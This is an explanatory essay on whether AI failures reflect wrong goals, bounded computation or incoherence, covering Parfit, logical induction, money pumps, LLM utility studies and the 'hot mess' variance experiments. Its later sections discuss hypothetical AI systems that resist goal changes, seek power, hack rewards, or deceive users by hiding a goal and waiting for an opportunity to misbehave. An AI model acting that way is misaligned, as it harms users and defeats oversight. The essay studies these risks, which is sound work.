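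In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that a desire cannot be contrary to reason, because reason is concerned with truth and falsehood and a desire does not represent anything as true. Reason discovers facts and finds means to ends, but in Hume's phrase it is "the slave of the passions". He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work, but he thought the fault then lies in the belief. He accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Expected utility theory similarly takes an agent's utilities as given. On this view, if the boat's only objective is points and circling earns the most, then circling is rational.

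The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a counterexample in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one the next day. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who suffers, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit concluded that the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because a pain's timing on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

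One reply on Hume's behalf is that the man's preferences conflict over time. On Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. If he paid for both changes, he would end up with his original appointment and less money. A follower of Hume can criticise this inconsistency without calling the indifference itself irrational.

But the inconsistency does not seem to be the main problem. Suppose the man books on Monday and cannot change the booking. Nobody can then take his money by selling him changes, but he will still go through severe pain to avoid mild pain, and the only thing in favour of his choice is the name of the day.

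Another reply is that people find the case so convincing because they picture an ordinary human with one strange quirk. The philosopher Sharon Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that a person could have this attitude as part of a fully coherent set of values, and that it would then not be a mistake. A defender of Parfit can answer that a coherent set of values may still contain an arbitrary distinction, just as an astrologer's beliefs may be consistent and still unreasonable. The dispute depends on whether people can have reasons to care about something regardless of what they already care about, which philosophers have not settled.

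Even if Parfit is right, his example shows fewer goals to be irrational than it may seem to. The man's attitude is odd because he draws a line between pains that are alike in every way that matters. The boat treats every point the same, so it draws no such line, and neither does an agent that always runs to the right. Calling their goals irrational requires the further claims that points and positions are not worth pursuing and that this gives even a machine a reason not to pursue them.

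A programmer could accidentally create something closer to Parfit's case by writing a reward formula that multiplies the harm of treatment by zero on Tuesdays. The clinic's treatment threshold would then fall to zero on that day, and a system trained on this reward would treat everyone who came in, including those who tested negative, even if it predicted the harm accurately. Hume would find no failure of reason in the system, while Parfit's argument suggests that there is one. On either view, the clinic would have to correct the formula, because the system's beliefs about the side effects would already be true.

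## The view that errors can be the best use of limited computation

The clinic system that reasons soundly applies Bayes' rule and compares two expected utilities. With one disease, one test and one treatment, this takes almost no time. With hundreds of each, the patient could die before the calculation finishes. Some researchers conclude that a system with limited time and memory may do best with a quick method that sometimes goes wrong, and that its errors then don't show that it is irrational.

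### Why no reasoner meets the ideal

Standard probability theory requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Nobody can meet this requirement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so in standard logic any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having worked it out. That would take what philosophers call logical omniscience, the ability to see every consequence of one's beliefs.

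The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that expected utility theory ignores the cost of thinking. To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for this cost, but suspected it would lead to paradox.

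Just keeping one's beliefs consistent can be too much work. Someone with opinions about how 300 yes-or-no questions bear on one another might have to check 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of answers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts often help, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

For a theory as rich as arithmetic, no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it follows from the axioms, even with unlimited time. Suppose one could, and we gave it the sentence "program p eventually stops". If p does stop, a record of its run amounts to a proof, so the sentence follows. If p never stops, the sentence is false, so it does not follow as long as the axioms prove only truths. We could therefore use the program to determine, for every p, whether p stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

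### What good belief looks like before the proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 depends only on standard axioms, so an ideal reasoner who accepted them would have been certain of the hypothesis as early as 1859. By that standard, a mathematician who thought it 90% likely in October 2026 was making an error, though most people would call that estimate sensible given the evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard that such a mathematician could meet.

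"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner who posts daily prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents expresses a probability of 90%. Traders may buy or sell at the posted prices, while a slow process publishes theorems as it proves them.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and from then on gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses have a limit and the possible gains do not. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit it. A strategy is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without that restriction, a trader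 could win by doing far more computation than the reasoner.

Traders can also profit from inconsistency without knowing which statements are true. Suppose shares in one statement cost 20 cents and shares in another cost 30 cents, and a trader buys ten of each for $5. If a proof then shows that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody finds out which is true.

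The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard, whatever the slow process proves. Such a program, called a logical inductor, learns patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, if some software always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, a logical inductor eventually becomes confident that the next output will be one of those three numbers, long before the run finishes. If the digits of π have no pattern that can be found quickly, the inductor settles on a probability of about 10% that a digit far along in the sequence is a 7.

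Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it is very inefficient and does not select which problems to work on. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. A reasoner who priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a million days and then corrected the price would lose only a finite amount, and could still be a logical inductor, so no finite list of a chatbot's answers could violate the criterion. The theorem shows that a standard for limited reasoners is possible, but it does not provide a way to test real ones.

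### From good enough to the best available

A limited system also has to decide when to stop thinking and act. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for choice by agents with limited information and computing power. Simon thought people often "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, this person takes it without looking at the other five.

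Satisficing doesn't specify how good is good enough. If a person's target is too low, they miss better gambles, and if it is too high, they search for too long. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Simon with a useful description of how people choose, but not with a general account of how to design an agent with limited computation.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list four goals that Russell distinguished for AI, which chess can illustrate. A perfectly rational player always makes the best move instantly. A calculatively rational player eventually finds the move that was best when it began to think, but Russell and Subramanian note that this could take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A player with bounded rationality, in Simon's sense, makes the first move that looks good enough. A bounded-optimal player runs the program that gets the best results possible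 with its hardware and the time on its clock.

The last of these has an exact definition. Let M be a machine and l a program that it can run. Let p(E) be the probability that the machine will face environment E, and U(l, M, E) the utility of what happens there when M runs l. The value of the program is

V(l) = sum over E of p(E) × U(l, M, E)

A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if no other program that M can run has a higher value. The definition of perfect rationality uses the same formula but takes the maximum over all policies, including those that no program on M could carry out in time.

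Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. It can hold about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results against chess grandmasters under tournament rules. So the standard is always attainable, even if nobody knows which program meets it.

The definition ranks whole programs because choosing the best amount of thought for each decision would itself take thought, often more than solving the original problem. A designer can do some of that work in advance and build in a simple rule for when to stop.

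### When a rough answer beats an exact one

Suppose one system serves a clinic, where 1% of people are sick, and a hospital, where 30% are. The hospital accounts for 90% of the positive tests. As before, treating a patient who tests positive has an expected utility of 3.05 at the hospital and −0.54 at the clinic.

The system can stop as soon as it reads a positive result, take the test's 90% sensitivity as the chance of disease, and treat. Or it can spend ten minutes retrieving the local records and applying Bayes' rule, and then treat only at the hospital. Each minute of delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.01 units.

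| Program | Expected utility before delay | Cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every positive at once | 2.69 | 0 | 2.69 |
| Retrieve records and apply Bayes' rule | 2.75 | 0.10 | 2.65 |
| Check the address and treat only at the hospital | 2.75 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

The first program commits the base-rate fallacy with every patient, yet on average it does better than the exact calculation. Correcting the fallacy would gain 0.054 units per patient, but a delay of only about five and a half minutes would cancel that gain. Patients at the clinic are still worse off because of the treatment, and the benefit of the speed goes to patients at the hospital.

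The third program takes one minute to check which site the patient is at, and it beats both of the others. So if the machine can run it, treating everyone immediately is not bounded-optimal. Someone who defends an error on these grounds has to show that it beats every available alternative, not just the slow, exact method.

The best program may also compute several answers in turn. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes with neural networks. Slower networks were more accurate, but the next letter could arrive at any moment. Their best program ran a quick network first and then slower ones, and used the best answer available when the next letter arrived. At six letters a minute, it did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

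### Human errors as economies of effort

Lieder and Griffiths apply these ideas to people, in a method they call resource-rational analysis. The best mental shortcut, or heuristic, is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

A researcher first describes the problem that some mental ability solves. The researcher then proposes which operations the mind has available and how much computation each takes, and works out which method would best balance performance against computation. If people's behaviour does not match the prediction, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis. People do not have to work out the best method themselves, because evolution and learning may have given them good heuristics.

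For example, people overestimate how often extreme events such as plane crashes happen. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this may come from a sensible habit of thinking first about the possibilities that matter most. They also cite work that attributes neglect of base rates to limited attention. Limited attention alone doesn't account for Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, because most of them could do the calculation after a single training session, so their brains could run a better method. To defend their original answers, we would have to count their lack of training as one of their limits. A fuller version of Lieder and Griffiths's equation allows for what people have had the chance to learn.

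### Whether training finds the best program

Training a network resembles a search for a bounded-optimal program. The network's design fixes the machine, each setting of the weights is a program, and low average loss stands in for high expected utility. A large network has to use the same weights for many tasks, so an error could be worth keeping if the capacity needed to remove it is more useful for other tasks.

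GPT-4's results on the cipher task may be an example. If a network cannot shift letters reliably, its decoding leaves several possible messages, and by Bayes' rule it should favour the more probable ones. Doing so makes it more accurate on ordinary messages and less accurate on odd ones, which fits GPT-4's results. But the shifting rule is simple, and the results do not show that GPT-4 lacked the capacity to learn it reliably.

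Nothing guarantees that training finds the best weights. It works by small changes, so it may stop at weights that no small change would improve, even if very different ones would do better. Russell and Subramanian prove a guarantee for a simpler learner, which learns a set of decision rules and estimates how good each one is. If each rule falls short of the best by at most ε, and each estimate is wrong by at most e, then with high probability the finished program falls short of the best by at most

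ε + 2e

The 2 is there because the learner may both overrate the program it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen. The proof assumes a learning method that reliably gets close to the best rule of a given size. No such general guarantee is known for training large language models.

It is also often unclear what an error saves. A standard language model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether the token is right or wrong. A fallacy might save capacity in the weights or shorten the written reasoning, but someone has to show that it does. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its empty results is hard to defend this way. Checking the token limit would have taken very little computation compared with running the experiment, and would have prevented a false finding.

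### The charge that this view excuses everything

A critic can make any program look optimal by choosing the costs of computation. If the most foolish program available costs nothing to run, and every other program costs more than any result could be worth, the foolish program is the best choice. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource-rational analysis puts the cost of thinking into the agent's utility function. Someone who may choose the costs freely is therefore choosing the agent's objective, and almost any behaviour can look rational under some objective.

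Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article press this point. Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that nothing restricts what may count as a constraint, so researchers can invent a new one for each finding. Davis and Marcus think the claim is meaningless when taken to its limit, because "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". They also mention parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord and people who die taking selfies, and it is hard to see how saving effort could justify those errors.

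Lieder and Griffiths reply that the constraints are real properties of the brain, which researchers should measure separately, for example by testing how fast people think or how much they can hold in memory. Where that is impossible, a model should have to predict behaviour it was not designed to explain. Such predictions can fail, so the theory can't be used to explain away every error. In experiments where people judge which way most of a set of dots is moving, for example, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that mental costs are hard to measure, and that poor performance can come from a bad strategy, a real limit or both.

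The resources that reasoning uses are easier to measure in computers. A developer can count tokens, memory and seconds, and can time how long the clinic's records take to retrieve. But the developer must also decide how much accuracy to give up to save a minute. If each minute of delay subtracts 0.005 units instead of 0.01, the exact calculation beats treating everyone at once, by 2.70 to 2.69. The developer must base the penalty for delay on how waiting affects patients, not on a wish to defend the program.

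Even when the trade-off is weighed correctly, some philosophers would keep the ideal standard and measure how far limited reasoners fall short of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* connects the dispute over lowering the standard to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody is required to do what they cannot do. For the clinic, much of the disagreement disappears if we judge the inference and the program separately. Treating 90% as the chance of disease breaks a norm of inference however little time is available, but installing a program that does so may still be the right decision.

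### Do language models economise?

Researchers have begun to apply resource rationality to language models. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a puzzle with 3 to 16 on-off variables. Two of the variables determined an output by a known rule, such as "both are on", and the model had to identify those two from a list of trials. It could test one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that did not fit. Hu and colleagues argue that elimination needs more memory but is the better strategy when there are many pairs.

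Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models attempted 3,000 puzzles, and another language model classified their written reasoning. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination when there were more, although training had not rewarded them for saving computation. DeepSeek-R1 probably did not check every pair in full, because the length of its written reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, while the number of pairs grows much faster.

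The shift was weaker, or almost absent, when the rule was "exactly one is on". Hu and colleagues think elimination was not worth the computation there, because each trial rules out too little. That explanation is doubtful because, if each variable is on half the time, a trial under this rule eliminates half of the pairs on average, compared with three-eighths under "both are on". The difficulty may instead be memory. When the output shows that both variables are on, the model can discard every variable that is off. Under the "exactly one" rule, it can usually discard only particular pairs, so it has to keep track of a longer list.

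Hu and colleagues did not independently measure the computation involved, so their result does not yet meet the standard that Lieder and Griffiths set. They acknowledge that the models may write long reasoning because they have trouble keeping track of information, not because they are deliberately allocating effort. The models may also have learned their choice of strategy from examples in their training data.

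An experimenter could test this by instructing each model to solve the same puzzles with each strategy in turn, and recording its accuracy and the number of tokens it used. The experimenter could then predict the number of variables at which switching strategies becomes worthwhile. If the models switched at about that number on new kinds of puzzle when free to choose, that would be good evidence that they economise on computation. If they kept to a strategy that used more tokens and gave worse answers, limited computation would not justify that choice.

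## The view that capable systems fail incoherently

In the explanations so far, a system's mistakes follow a pattern, for example because it takes a shortcut that saves time or pursues a goal that earned rewards in training. Some researchers think the failures of capable systems often follow no such pattern, because a system that fails may do one thing on the first attempt and something unrelated on the next. They dispute a common expectation in AI safety that capable agents will become coherent, meaning that their choices will fit a single consistent set of objectives.

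### Money pumps

The usual argument for coherence is that agents without it lose things they value. Suppose a learned system buys equipment for the clinic. It prefers scanner A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay a $10 fee to exchange any scanner for one it prefers. It owns A. A dealer offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the system pays the fee each time. It now owns the scanner it started with and has $30 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

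Philosophers call this a money pump. No set of utilities fits the system's choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defends the link between avoiding such losses and having consistent utilities in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out and rejects the general argument. Its first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Its second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. People who accept the argument often add that these agents will tend to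 acquire power and resist attempts to change their goals.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley thinks that the first premise is false. One of the results that people cite for it is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with some probability. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
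- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

The theorem shows that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. It implies nothing about what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. Money-pump arguments are meant to show what happens to such an agent, but they need further assumptions.

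The scanner buyer's preferences violate transitivity. Thornley is more interested in agents whose preferences violate completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

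A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The person has no preference against swapping the egg for the album, or against then swapping the album for a slightly less valuable egg, but making both trades leaves them worse off. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg, they keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy never makes them act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for completeness and the other three axioms, but the arguments for those three assume completeness.

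One commenter replied with a small theorem. Let f(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to switch from x to y, and suppose that a dealer can never make money by leading the agent through a series of switches that ends where it began. Then if f(A, B) and f(B, C) are both positive, f(C, A) must be negative, or the dealer could profit by leading the agent from A to B to C and back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which falls far short of proving that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Another reply objected that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Much of this dispute is about words, and Thornley and the first commenter agreed that such theorems cannot show on their own that an AI system will have goals.

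Thornley's policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't follow the policy across conversations. Some inconsistent systems are therefore easier to exploit than an agent that follows the policy. But a preference cycle does no harm until someone offers trades that exploit it, so training that never includes such trades may leave the cycle in place, just as it can leave a fallacy that rarely affects the loss. Whether capable systems become coherent is therefore an empirical question.

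### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They put each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted utilities to the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to another around an average μ(x), with a spread σ(x), and

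P(choose x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Utilities fitted the larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with their highest utility over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, some of them disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American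 lives for one Japanese life.

They also found that GPT-4o's choices about delayed payments followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, which fits less well with coherence. Suppose an agent values money at the amount divided by (1 + months of delay). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it will change its mind and prefer the $1,000, like Parfit's man with his Tuesday operation.

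The sizes of the fitted utilities also depend on wording. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* describes a discussion with the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried several versions of the questions. When each option stated who would die as well as who would live, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to about 1.7. The original study's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, but accepted that the models do not have a single utility function.

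*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It turns each of 100 of the original outcomes into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Models ranked pairs from the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time. They then chose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator. A model with consistent values should choose the happiness at least as often when there is more of it. GLM-4.5 chose it less often at two of the six steps up the ladder.

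Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences never went down. This figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because in the alligator example the model made only 20 choices at each step. If its true chances of choosing the happiness at two neighbouring steps were 50% and 60%, it would still choose the happiness less often at the 60% step about a fifth of the time, by luck. By a looser measure, also in *Incoherent Values?*, sequences that could only rise or only fall explained most of the variation, with an average R² of 0.932. The models' preferences had a clear general direction, with many local reversals.

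Scores did not reliably rise with model size. Ministral 3B, a small model, scored 58.2%, while the much more capable GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% in one configuration and 41.3% in another. Post-training seems to matter more than size. GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% before post-training and over 70% after it. Letting models write out their reasoning also usually raised their scores.

Models can also be inconsistent about other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user and asked how much that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost $150. The price of the second could then rise by $60 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model answers $20 when asked directly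 for that increase, no single set of values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers so that random variation would not count as inconsistency, and still found large inconsistencies in all three domains. These faults are in the models' beliefs about a user, and are little evidence of what the models themselves pursue.

Even consistent choices may not amount to an objective. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is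 about chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

A conscientious translator would also do equally good work for any client, so this result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless. But the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so consequences could affect their performance. The rankings seem to describe how a model answers a certain kind of question. In these tasks, the models didn't appear to work toward the outcomes they ranked highly.

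### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that capable systems would behave coherently well before these experiments. He noted that humans are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If the theory is right, a highly capable machine is unlikely to pursue one wrong goal consistently and skillfully, and its failures would be more like industrial accidents.

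He tested the idea by asking scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. One group ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence, and neither knew his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence.

There were only 11 raters, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that people may find clever behaviour harder to understand, which would make the rankings less reliable. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can't follow what it is doing. His question also combined several ideas, including how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how far the entity undermines itself. A person with many interests fits a single utility function badly but may do little to undermine themselves.

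An incoherent agent can still be harmful. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one critic objected that a powerful agent need not be more coherent than a weaker one to harm it. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that a system's influence on its environment matters more than its coherence. Sohl-Dickstein's own rough formula allows for this, since it multiplies an agent's total capability by the fraction it applies coherently to get its effective capability. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30. A commenter gave the example of Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, though probably less coherent.

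### Splitting error into bias and variance

A survey of opinions could not settle how machines fail, so Sohl-Dickstein joined a group that measured their errors. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into bias, the error in a model's average answer, and variance, how much individual answers differ from that average.

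Consider a question with three options, of which the first is correct. Write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that the correct answer is (1, 0, 0). Suppose a model answers ten times and chooses the first option five times, the second three times and the third twice. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and

squared bias = (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.38

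A right answer has a squared error of 0. A wrong one has a squared error of 2, because it puts a 0 where there should be a 1 and a 1 where there should be a 0. Five of the ten answers are wrong, so the average error is 1. The variance is the rest of the error:

variance = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62

Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is also 0.62 here. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a squared bias of 2, no variance, and an error-incoherence of 0.

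| Times each option is chosen (first is correct) | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 9, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The model in the last row is right nine times out of ten and has the highest error-incoherence. The measure describes the nature of a model's errors rather than their number. When all the wrong answers are the same, error-incoherence equals the share of answers that are right.

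For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. For their main multiple-choice results, they use a version based on cross-entropy, but they found similar patterns with squared error.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times. For the repairs, the researchers recorded which tests the program passed after each attempt and calculated bias and variance from the results.

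Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions, in every task where it could be measured. Long reasoning often means the question is hard, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

The experiments could have come out the other way. A commenter on LessWrong thought their result trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are variance. But a mistake that a model repeats every time is bias. In the simplest case, where there is only one tempting wrong answer, making more mistakes lowers error-incoherence.

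The result does not show that longer reasoning makes models erratic. When the researchers used the developers' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model whose reasoning is already confused tends to reason for longer.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. That can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors also build up, and faster. Suppose each step adds an average error of 0.1 in one direction and an independent random error with a variance of 1. After 10 steps, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 10, so variance makes up 91% of the total. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is 1,000, or 9% of the total. For variance's share of the total to rise with task length, later random errors must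 depend on earlier ones, or the system must correct its consistent errors better than its random ones.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which the researchers take to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

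*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the paper emphasised the few results in which larger models were less consistent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions. The post also objects to the word "incoherence", which the paper first used for its measure, because a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it is hardly ever wrong.

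One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised their blog post to describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Another author called the central finding about length extremely robust. Because people give more capable models longer tasks, this author still expects their failures to become less consistent. However, the language models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones can work on their own for much longer.

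### From inconsistent errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues want to use these numbers to predict whether advanced systems will pursue wrong goals. They describe failures with high bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". But a system can have high bias without having the wrong objective, as the clinic's three faulty systems show. All three wrongly treat every patient who tests positive, so each has a squared bias of 2 and an error-incoherence of 0. Only the underpriced system has the wrong objective, while the prevalence-blind system makes the same reasoning error every time.

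The paper partly allows for this by splitting bias into two parts. The first is the average distance between what the model does and what the training objective rewards, and the second is the distance between that objective and what the designers intended. But the first part still combines reasoning errors with wrong goals that the model picked up in training. The second part was close to zero in these experiments because the researchers chose tasks with reliable answer keys. They warn that where the training objective is badly specified, the second part could dominate as models improve. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, and their results are not evidence that it will decline.

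The opposite inference also fails, because an agent with a fixed goal may vary its behaviour. Suppose a model can identify the correct answer to the three-option question but has the goal of misleading its users without arousing suspicion. It might answer correctly half the time and divide its wrong answers between the other two options. Its ten answers could split 5, 3 and 2, exactly like those of a confused model without that goal. A commenter made a similar point about rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. A perfect player would therefore look incoherent to anyone who scored its individual moves.

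One of the paper's authors replied that a deceptive system would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its users do not want. That is true if researchers measure the outcome the system is after, such as whether its users end up misled. But Hägele and colleagues measured answers to separate questions and the software tests a program passes, and a deceptive system need not show high bias on those.

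High variance may still be weak evidence against a hidden goal. Another commenter argued that a system very good at getting what it wanted would have no reason to act at random unless randomness helped it, so most of its failures should look alike. The CoinRun result supports this, since the agent that had learned to run to the right did so almost every time. If failures on long tasks vary with no purpose anyone can find, ordinary mistakes become the more likely explanation. But this evidence would cover only the failures researchers had observed, and a system that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave would not have produced the important failure yet.

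Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what it does next. Only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. The critical post replies that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet language models write it very well because developers train them to. A co-author accepted the comparison and said that this was the point, because every useful property takes work, and it is unclear whether skill at pursuing a goal or the right goal will prove harder to instil. Companies are working on that skill, since they want agents that can finish long projects.

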